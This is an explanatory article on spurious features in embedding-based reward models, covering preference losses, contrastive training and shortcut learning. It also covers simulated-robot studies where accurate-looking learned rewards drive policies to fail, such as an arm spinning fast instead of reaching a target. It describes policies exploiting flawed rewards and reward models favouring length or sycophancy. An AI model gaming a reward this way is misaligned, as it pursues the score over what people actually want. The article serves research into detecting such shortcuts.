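# Spurious features in embedding-based reward models and how to detect them

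## What an embedding-based reward model is and when a feature counts as spurious

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement. Engineers use these scores in place of human judgement to train another model when no program can check whether the behaviour is good, for example whether an explanation is clear. An embedding-based reward model computes its score from an embedding, the vector (often a thousand or more numbers) that a neural network uses to represent its input. Such a model can agree with human judges on nearly every test example and still respond to the wrong property, such as the length of an answer instead of its content. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature.

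Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The technique is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

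The policy is the model or agent that trains to earn the reward. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also describes a simpler use called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods favour whatever raises the score, including the reward model's errors, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from.

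### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so most training data for reward models consist of preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, or two trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions), with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the chance of an item winning depends on the difference in strength. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

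$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses score the same, the formula gives each an even chance and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, its probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

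The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The label also doesn't record why one response was preferred. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) points out that one comparison conveys at most one bit of information, so the reward model can fit the choice using any feature that correlates with it.

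### Three ways to get a reward from an embedding

Reward models built from language models usually have a linear head. The network takes the prompt and response as input, and its last layer produces a vector $h$, the hidden state, at the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The head multiplies each number in $h$ by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant $b$, so the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the score difference is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$.

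In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding-based reward model" more narrowly, only for a small model fitted to fixed embeddings. A typical example is a three-layer network with under 0.6 million parameters. They contrast it with a language model whose weights are all updated during reward training. The distinction matters for spurious features because a small model on fixed embeddings can only use features that the encoder already carries, whereas full training can also strengthen or remove features in the embedding.

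A second design, used in robotics, computes the reward as the inner product of two embeddings. Hwang and colleagues encode each step of a trajectory as a vector and combine these vectors into one trajectory embedding $\phi(\tau)$. A language encoder turns an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into a task embedding $v$ of the same size, and the reward is $\phi(\tau) \cdot v$. The language encoder stays frozen, so training with the Bradley–Terry loss can only change how trajectories map to vectors.

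The remaining design needs no preference pairs. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which learned from captioned pictures by a contrastive loss, a loss that pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes others apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and reward the agent by the cosine similarity between the sentence and a picture of the current state:

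$$r(s) = \frac{t \cdot i(s)}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert i(s) \rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the text embedding and $i(s)$ is the image embedding of state $s$. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps the result between −1 and 1 and makes it depend only on their directions.

All three designs compare an embedding with a reference vector: the head's weights, the task embedding or the embedding of the goal sentence. Suppose changing one attribute of the input, such as its colour, shifts the embedding by a vector $\delta$. With a linear head whose weights are $w$, the reward changes by $w \cdot \delta$. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$, the reward stays the same even if the embedding clearly records the colour. The inner-product design works the same way, and cosine similarity differs only in that it also divides by the lengths of the vectors.

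### Size or colour

A causal feature is a property that people's preferences depend on, so changing it alone changes the preference. A spurious feature appears alongside the preferred behaviour in the training data but is not the reason people prefer it. Hwang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. Size is the causal feature and colour is the spurious one, but a reward model could predict the labels from either.

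Suppose a reward gives a box $a$ points for being large and $b$ points for being red, and every training pair compares a large red box, which is preferred, with a small blue one. The preferred box scores $a + b$ and the other scores 0. The loss depends only on the sum, so a reward with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ fits exactly as well as one with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$. The usual check, accuracy on randomly held-out pairs, does not distinguish them either, because those pairs have the same pattern and both rewards score 100 per cent. More pairs of the same kind would not help. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one does distinguish them. The difference in score is $a - b$, so the reward wrongly gives the small red box the higher score whenever colour carries more weight than size.

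Researchers had met this problem before reward models existed, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these cases together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, sometimes from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. In their own toy experiment, a network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because the training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. Its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched. They concluded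 that tests on data from the training distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply the idea to language reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their candidate spurious features include length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They describe the failure as a drop in accuracy on test pairs where the desired qualities are distributed as in training but the spurious attributes no longer correlate with the chosen response.

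### The causes behind a label

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, represent preference learning as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the causal features to the true reward, and from the true rewards of two trajectories to the preference label. Another arrow runs from human noise and bias to the label. The nuisance features have no arrow into the true reward, but they correlate with the causal features, either because both have a common cause or because of how the data was collected (for example, if the only large box in the laboratory was red). The learned reward takes both causal and nuisance features as input and is fit only to the labels.

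When annotators make mistakes, even the correct rule disagrees with some labels, so test accuracy alone, whether 70 or 97 per cent, does not show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Tien and colleagues also consider a case in which people respond to something the learner cannot observe. If the robot's sensors did not register size, colour would be the best remaining predictor. A reward can also go wrong using only causal variables, if it combines them in a way that happens to work on the training data.

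Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, which in principle helps separate their effects. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out conditions under which preference data identify the causal effect of each feature. One condition is that every combination of features must have some chance of appearing. For example, the data can identify the separate effects of size and color even if large blue boxes are rare, as long as they can occur, but this takes a lot of data.

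Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a set of language-model responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They built artificial labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on new pairs like the training data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on pairs where the correlation was negative. Both features are causal here, so the experiment concerns a reward model that weights causal features wrongly more than one that relies on a non-causal feature. Even so, accuracy on pairs like the training data does not reveal the problem, and the natural correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, well within the range they tested.

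### When length is wanted

Colour never matters to someone who needs room for toys, but other attributes are harder to classify. Length is the standard example. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that users sometimes ask for longer answers, and that people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly note that the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. An attribute's value also depends on the reader. In another of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon, so a model trained on everyone's pooled labels may reward jargon where a lay reader would not.

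Formal definitions tend to exclude this difficulty by assumption. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which proposes the training method Crome, analyses an idealised case in which the true reward depends only on causal attributes and no causal attribute affects a spurious one. Length often breaks the second condition, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

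A workable standard for calling a feature spurious has to specify what is held fixed while the feature varies. For mathematics answers, *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length make no difference to the reward between equally correct answers, so that padding alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Blunter corrections can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias weakened the link between reward and length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

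### Encoding, using and harming

Three claims about a spurious feature are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the embedding encodes the feature, so the colour of the box, for example, can be recovered from the vector. A stronger claim is that the reward depends on the feature, so changing the colour alone changes the score. The strongest is that this dependence is harmful, meaning that a policy that optimises the reward behaves worse by the true standard than it would if the reward ignored the feature.

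Finding a property encoded in an embedding does not show that the reward model uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in a network from information that its later computations depend on, and cite evidence from brains as well as machines. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers deleted encoded information from language models and measured the effect. How easily a simple classifier could read a property before deletion was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it. A general-purpose embedding contains much information that any given reward ignores, as the earlier case of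 $w \cdot \delta = 0$ suggests.

A reward model's use of a spurious feature does not prove that the feature causes harm. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification only when a learned reward has low test error but a policy optimised for it performs poorly on the true reward. A learned reward can follow the wrong rule without leading to poor behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict reward in a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network had in effect learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers erased the block from the image, the network predicted a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached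 the goal.

They then used the same network in a grid with two goal blocks, where it wrongly scored reaching a goal at about 0 and everything else at slightly less than 0. Policies trained on those scores did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues also describe a world where the learned reward would fail. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks on contact, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing by the true reward.

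## Why the training loss does not rule out shortcuts

The Bradley–Terry loss cannot separate size from colour when every large box in the training data is red. Adding a second loss that acts on the embedding itself can extract more information from the same data. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) added a contrastive loss in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, and their reward models became more accurate. But the extra loss does not rule out shortcuts either, and research on contrastive learning explains why.

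### A contrastive loss for preference pairs

Nath and colleagues start from a language model with a linear head. For each preference pair they sample four hidden states, each at a single token. Two come from the preferred response, one later than the other, and form the positive pair. The negative pair consists of one hidden state from anywhere in the preferred response and one from anywhere in the rejected response. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the cosine similarities of the positive and negative pairs, the contrastive loss is

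$$L_C = -\log \sigma(f^+) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(f^-)\big)$$

The full training loss is $L = L_R + \lambda L_C$, where $L_R$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\lambda$ is 0.5. $L_C$ is 1.39 when both cosines are zero, and it reaches its minimum of 0.63 when the two hidden states from the preferred response point in the same direction and the hidden state from the rejected response points in the opposite direction.

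Because the sampled hidden states can come from the middle of a response, the model also learns something about unfinished answers, with no extra annotation. After training, Nath and colleagues average the final hidden states of all the preferred responses in the training set to get a goal vector. They use the cosine between this vector and the hidden state at any token to estimate how promising the answer looks so far.

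The loss comes from a method for training agents to reach goals, which Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. There, the positive example for a state $s$ and action $a$ is a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, and the negative example is a state from a random point in the data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the similarity function with the lowest loss is

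$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of reaching state $g$ later, with less weight on the distant future, and the denominator is how common $g$ is overall. An agent that picks the action with the highest $f^*$ therefore picks the one most likely to lead to $g$. This means $f^*$ gives a Q-function, the expected future reward of an action, up to a constant factor for each goal.

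The language version differs from this in two ways. It uses cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues use an inner product with no upper limit, so the proof applies only loosely. It also takes negatives from the rejected response instead of a random one. By the same reasoning, the best similarity function now depends on the ratio of how often a hidden state occurs later in preferred responses to how often it occurs in rejected ones. Any property that is more common in preferred responses raises that ratio, whether or not it is why people preferred them.

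The contrastive loss can even fall because of a property that has nothing to do with preference. Suppose one solution in each pair names its variables with single letters and the other with whole words, and the styles are assigned at random. An encoder could map the first style to a vector and the second to its opposite. The two hidden states from the preferred solution would then always match, the one from the rejected solution would always point the other way, and $L_C$ would be at its minimum. This shortcut does little damage because it does not lower the Bradley–Terry loss, and the two styles' vectors cancel out when the goal vector averages over preferred solutions. They would not cancel if single letters were more common in preferred solutions.

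### What the method improved

For their main experiments, Nath and colleagues built 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 mathematics problems. In each pair, the preferred solution had a correct final answer and the other had an incorrect one. They measured the reward models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Adding the contrastive loss raised AUROC from 0.805 to 0.852 on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, and from 0.618 to 0.708 on the harder MATH benchmark. It raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average across five benchmarks that supplied no training problems. On Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 68.2 to 70.5 per cent.

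The better rewards also produced somewhat better policies. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against the contrastive reward model solved 80.5 per cent of GSM8k problems, compared with 79.3 per cent for one trained against the ordinary reward model. The largest gain was on algebra222, one of the benchmarks outside the training data, where accuracy rose from 65.8 to 70.9 per cent.

These tests involve a distribution shift, since the problems came from new sources and a different language model wrote the solutions. But a cue that accompanies correct solutions in one set of mathematics problems may well accompany them in another. None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, reverses a cue, for example by comparing a terse correct solution with a polished wrong one. The gains therefore show that the embedding became more useful for this kind of problem, but not whether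 the model checks the reasoning or recognises what correct solutions tend to look like.

Nath and colleagues report one form of entanglement. For partial responses, the reward and the cosine with the goal vector had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. They warn that a policy could exploit this, because an unfinished answer can score highly just by looking promising. Replacing the linear head with a small network lowered the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92, but also slightly reduced AUROC on most benchmarks. They also ran reinforcement learning for five times as long and saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. Accuracy on GSM8k went from 80.2 to 81.1 per cent. They suggest that the low learning rate may have kept the policy from drifting far enough to find a flaw.

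In another experiment, Nath and colleagues built a goal vector by averaging the embeddings of 20 responses that human raters had scored highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, and used it to steer a language model as it wrote. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered answers to those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples, most often for complexity (60.8 per cent of comparisons) and least often for helpfulness (54.8 per cent). One steered answer added exact conversions to kilograms and grams, but wrongly placed the pound in the metric system. Nath and colleagues call another, about slot machines, generally incorrect. A few examples prove little, but they show that an answer can be more detailed without being more accurate.

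Contrastive losses have since appeared in preference learning for control tasks. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses one to build preference information into the embeddings of an agent's trajectories.

### Solutions that discard a feature

The theory of what contrastive losses leave out comes mostly from work on images. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, studied InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss. For an image $x$, an altered copy $x^+$ (cropped or flipped, for instance) and $m$ other images $x_i^-$, it is

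$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

averaged over the data. The encoder $f$ outputs vectors of length 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss depends on the most similar negatives. The loss is low when an image lies much closer to its own altered copy than to other images.

Robinson and colleagues define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the encoder's embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. The encoder distinguishes the feature if different values lead to embeddings in separate regions. They first show that, for any given feature, among the encoders with the lowest possible loss, some suppress it and others distinguish it.

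The proof constructs both kinds of encoder. With a very large number of negatives, InfoNCE splits into two terms. The first is smallest when an image and its altered copy have the same embedding, and the second is smallest when the embeddings of all images spread evenly over the sphere. Suppose each image has a colour and a shape, each drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives an image and its copy the same embedding, and its embeddings cover the sphere evenly, so it minimises both terms. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. The colour encoder discards shape completely, and further training on the same loss would not recover it because the loss is already at its minimum.

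A second result is that every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses features that do not vary within a comparison. For example, if an image, its copy and all the negatives have the same shape, then shape cannot help the encoder pick out the copy. The choice of negatives therefore affects which features the encoder learns.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. They trained seven more on STL-digits, in which copies of a handwritten digit cover a photograph of an object. For each encoder, they measured how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the embedding. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour and digits better, but shape, texture and the photographed object worse. The loss is therefore a poor guide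 for choosing among encoders when shape matters. However, the encoders differed in temperature and in how hard their negatives were, so the correlation does not show that training a single encoder for longer would make it worse at shape.

A lower temperature or harder negatives improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Robinson and colleagues then tried a method they call implicit feature modification, which shifts each negative's embedding towards the image's own during training and shifts the copy's embedding away from it. This weakens whatever features the encoder currently relies on. Combining this harder task with the original one improved the encoding of all three features at every temperature they tested.

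Training can suppress a feature almost completely. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph in separate colour channels. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, a linear classifier recovered the digit 99 per cent of the time and the photographed object 10 per cent of the time, which is chance for ten classes. With a second method, MoCo-v2, the figures were 98 and 77 per cent, so the severity of suppression depends heavily on the details of training.

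### How far the theory applies to preferences

Preference data do not meet the assumptions behind these proofs. Correctness is usually a yes-or-no property or a grade rather than a point drawn uniformly from a sphere, and it is not independent of the spurious features. The image experiments also use an altered copy of the same picture as the positive, whereas Nath and colleagues use two parts of one response. The theorem therefore does not prove that their loss has an optimal solution that discards correctness.

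When features are correlated, an encoder can also ignore one of them without meeting the formal definition of suppression. Suppose correct answers tend to be more confident than incorrect ones, and an encoder records only confidence. Its embeddings of correct and incorrect answers will still differ on average, so by the formal definition it does not suppress correctness. A classifier fitted to those embeddings would predict correctness better than chance, but only because correctness is correlated with confidence.

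Real data are in one respect less prone to this problem than the theory suggests, because the proof depends on either feature alone being enough to minimise the loss. If confidence and correctness each predict most of the labels but fail on different pairs, a model that uses both can reach a lower loss than a model that uses only one. This advantage shrinks as the spurious feature comes closer to predicting every label in the training set.

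Some later results are closer to preference learning because they concern losses that use labels. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a loss that pulls together the embeddings of all examples with the same label. In its example, the labels are "dog" and "cat", and some animals of each kind are fluffy. Every solution with the lowest loss gives all the training examples of dogs the same embedding. Some of these solutions still represent fluffiness in new pictures, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards simple solutions of this kind. In the paper's experiments, networks learned to separate the subgroups early in training and later stopped separating them.

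If the labels were "preferred" and "rejected", the lost detail might be what made each response good. This extrapolates from Xue and colleagues' theorems, which they proved for a linear model with independent features. Even so, their analysis shows that the loss alone does not determine which features the model retains, because several solutions have the same loss and the training algorithm determines which one the model reaches.

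A larger embedding does not always solve the problem. Xue and colleagues find that it can help with unlabelled data, but Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) show in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that training can get stuck. They take the best solution for a small embedding, which has to leave something out, and pad its vectors with zeros to fit a larger embedding. The loss stays the same and the gradient is still zero, so training that reaches this solution has little to move it away. The best achievable loss also barely improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so a solution that leaves information out can come very close to the optimum. The reward models of Nath and colleagues have 4,096 dimensions, far beyond that point.

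### Features that are easier to extract

When two features predict the reward equally well, a pretrained language model tends to rely on the one it can already detect more easily. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to the rating.

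The researchers measured how extractable each feature was before this training began. They fitted a classifier to detect the feature and calculated its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the classifier and the labels. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description. In the basic version of the experiment, every training prompt had either both features or neither, so the policy could earn the same reward by relying on either. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the more reward the policy later earned on prompts with only one of the two.

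Cruz and colleagues then added counterexamples, which are training prompts with the spurious feature but not the target feature. The number the policy needed to handle such prompts well depended on the target feature. It needed none for the most extractable targets, but counterexamples had to make up 1 per cent of the training data for a target based on the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent for the rating, and 50 per cent for a target based on counting spaces.

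These experiments tested policies, not reward models, and each involved a single spurious feature. They also excluded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. They build on an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues, which found the same tendency in language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, a setup closer to how a reward model learns. Reward models are therefore likely to use tone, length and formatting as shortcuts, since these are probably much easier to extract than the validity of an argument. The amount of counter-evidence that is enough for one cue may also be far too little for another.

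### Comparisons that make a feature necessary

More data about a feature does not help if the loss can fall without it. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) gives an example from audio. An embedding model had become worse at recognising emotion in speech after training on a large set of spoken words. Fine-tuning it on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left its accuracy on emotions at 21 per cent. Fine-tuning for the same number of passes on 7,442 clips, in which actors spoke twelve fixed sentences in six emotional tones, raised accuracy to 51 per cent.

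For example, one caption in the larger set described a man yelling with ducks in the background. The model could match that clip to its caption by the ducks and ignore the voice. When everyone speaks the same few sentences, the words don't help the model find the right caption, so it has to use the emotion. Tonmoy tested this explanation by restructuring the larger set's captions so that they differed only in emotion. With the audio unchanged, accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points. Grouping clips with similar scenes but keeping their varied captions had no such effect.

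An experiment by Nath and colleagues fits the same pattern. In one variant, they compared hidden states from arbitrary responses, which could belong to different problems. AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.626 on MATH. On Asdiv, one of the benchmarks outside the training data, it fell from 0.854 to 0.723, well below the 0.829 of an ordinary reward model. This is probably because a model can tell responses to different problems apart by subject rather than correctness. Comparing two responses to the same problem removes that shortcut, but a model can still tell them apart by differences in tone or layout.

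### A confident wrong answer

A goal vector can rank answers by the wrong property. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, one for whether an answer is correct and one for whether it sounds confident, each +1 or −1. If all the preferred responses in the training data sound confident and 80 per cent of them are correct, the first coordinate averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second averages 1, so the goal vector is (0.6, 1).

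A wrong but confident answer has the embedding (−1, 1), and its cosine with the goal vector is

$$\frac{(-1)(0.6) + (1)(1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.36}} \approx +0.24$$

A correct but hesitant answer, (1, −1), gets −0.24. Correct and confident answers get 0.97, so the score looks excellent as long as correctness and confidence occur together. In one experiment, Nath and colleagues discarded any solution whose cosine fell below zero at any token. Here, that rule would keep a confident wrong answer and discard the hesitant correct one.

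The outcome depends on how strongly the embedding represents each property. If the coordinate for correctness were ±1.3 instead of ±1, the correct hesitant answer would score slightly higher than the incorrect confident one. The mistake is more likely when the encoder represents correctness weakly because it is hard to extract. The outcome also depends on how accurate the labels are. If every preferred response were correct, as in the mathematics data, the goal vector would be (1, 1) and both mixed answers would score zero.

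The average also leaves out the rejected responses. If those were all confident too, confidence would not distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, but it would still be in the goal vector. Contrastive training might shrink that coordinate because it does not help separate the two, but averaging does not remove it.

A linear head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can make the same mistake, even though it takes the rejected responses into account. Suppose the rejected responses are all hesitant and 20 per cent of them are correct, independently of the response they are paired with. Starting from zero, the weights on correctness and confidence first grow in the ratio 0.6 to 1, the same direction as the goal vector. The confident response is preferred in every pair, but in 4 per cent of pairs the rejected response is correct and the preferred one is wrong. As training continues,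 the weight on correctness therefore levels off at about 0.69, while the weight on confidence keeps growing unless a penalty on large weights or early stopping prevents it. Throughout training, the wrong confident answer scores higher than the correct hesitant one, and the gap widens as the loss falls.

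## Robot experiments on causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences

Simulated robots let researchers test directly whether a shortcut does harm. The simulator's reward defines the task, so researchers can use it to label preference pairs, fit a reward model to the labels, train a policy on that model and score the policy by the original reward. Tien and colleagues published the first systematic study of this kind in 2022. Their reward models ranked more than 90 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, yet the robots trained on them often failed at the task.

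### Looking inside a learned reward

Two years earlier, Michaud and colleagues looked for such faults by inspecting the reward model itself. They fitted networks to the true reward rather than to preferences. They mainly used saliency maps, which show how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. One version uses the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when a single input changes slightly. Another blurs one region of an image at a time and records the effect on the reward.

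A gradient map gave the first sign of the faulty rule in the grid world, where the network's output depended only on whether a goal block was visible. The network received images from before and after each move. The correct rule needs both, but the map showed that the "before" image had almost no effect on the output.

They also tried the blurring method on Atari games. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball, but in Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier. Even so, a policy trained on the noisy reward scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward under the same conditions.

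A saliency map therefore shows what a reward depends on, but not whether a policy trained on that reward will behave badly. Doubling every reward changes the output a lot but leaves the best policy unchanged. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the output, but it can send the agent to the wrong state.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They paired each trajectory with every other and labelled the resulting 52,326 pairs by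 the true reward.

The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs were state variables and actions, such as joint angles, motor torques and the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The researchers tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

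| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Task success, policy trained on learned reward | Task success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A policy can also fail because the training algorithm did not find good behaviour. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both the successful and the failing policy with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher, by 45.0 to 3.4 in Reacher, 277.2 to 124.0 in Feeding and 16.6 to 10.3 in Itch Scratching, whereas the successful policy should have scored higher if policy training had been the problem. Because the learned reward favours the failing behaviour, it would not steer a stronger algorithm back to the successful policy.

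In the experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the failure was in policy training. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward also scored the second policy higher, 816 to 191, so training did not find a policy that the learned reward rated better. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's true reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the input variables.

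As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.437 and then 0.603, but success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 0.013. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this gap between accuracy and behaviour can arise more generally. They proved that a low enough expected test error guarantees that an optimised policy loses little true reward, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can still do badly.

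### How each reward went wrong

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and a penalty for large torques. But faster states had slightly higher rewards on average in the training data, so the reward model learned to give a small reward for angular velocity, which hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. If the model gives 0.01 points per unit of speed and the arm never exceeds 10 units in the training data, speed adds at most 0.1 points per step. An arm spinning at 200 units earns 2 points per step, which could outweigh the model's whole reward for reaching the target. The problem did not show up on the test pairs, and the model correctly ranked an arm that only folded below one that reached the target.

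In Feeding, the reward model used the right variable but learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along the front-to-back axis, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind the head. The true reward falls with distance in either direction, like $-|d|$. But in nearly all the training trajectories the spoon approaches from the front, where $d$ is negative and $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a reward that rises with $d$ fits them just as well. At $d = 0.3$, behind the head, the correct term is −0.3 and the learned one is +0.3, so the learned reward favours moving the spoon past the mouth.

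The spoon's distance from the mouth is a causal feature, so this error differs from the usual case, in which a model relies on an irrelevant cue. Removing the irrelevant variables did not fix the error or improve performance on Feeding.

Itch Scratching requires the tool to touch the right spot, the point of contact to have moved far enough since the last touch, and the force to stay below a limit. The reward model's inputs included all this information, but it learned to reward movement in the arm's last two joints, along with a signed distance like the one in Feeding. As a result, the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. Success rose sharply when the researchers added one variable that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that networks rely on a few variables that correlate with the reward throughout a trajectory, and so miss a rule in which each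 variable matters only in certain contexts.

### Irrelevant inputs, hidden causes and wrong labels

Reacher's input contained several variables that don't affect the true reward, including joint angles and angular velocities. Tien and colleagues call these distractors. The policy performed worse the more distractors they left in, and drastically better when they removed them all. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the preference data contained some evidence against the distractors. The Itch Scratching policy still failed without distractors.

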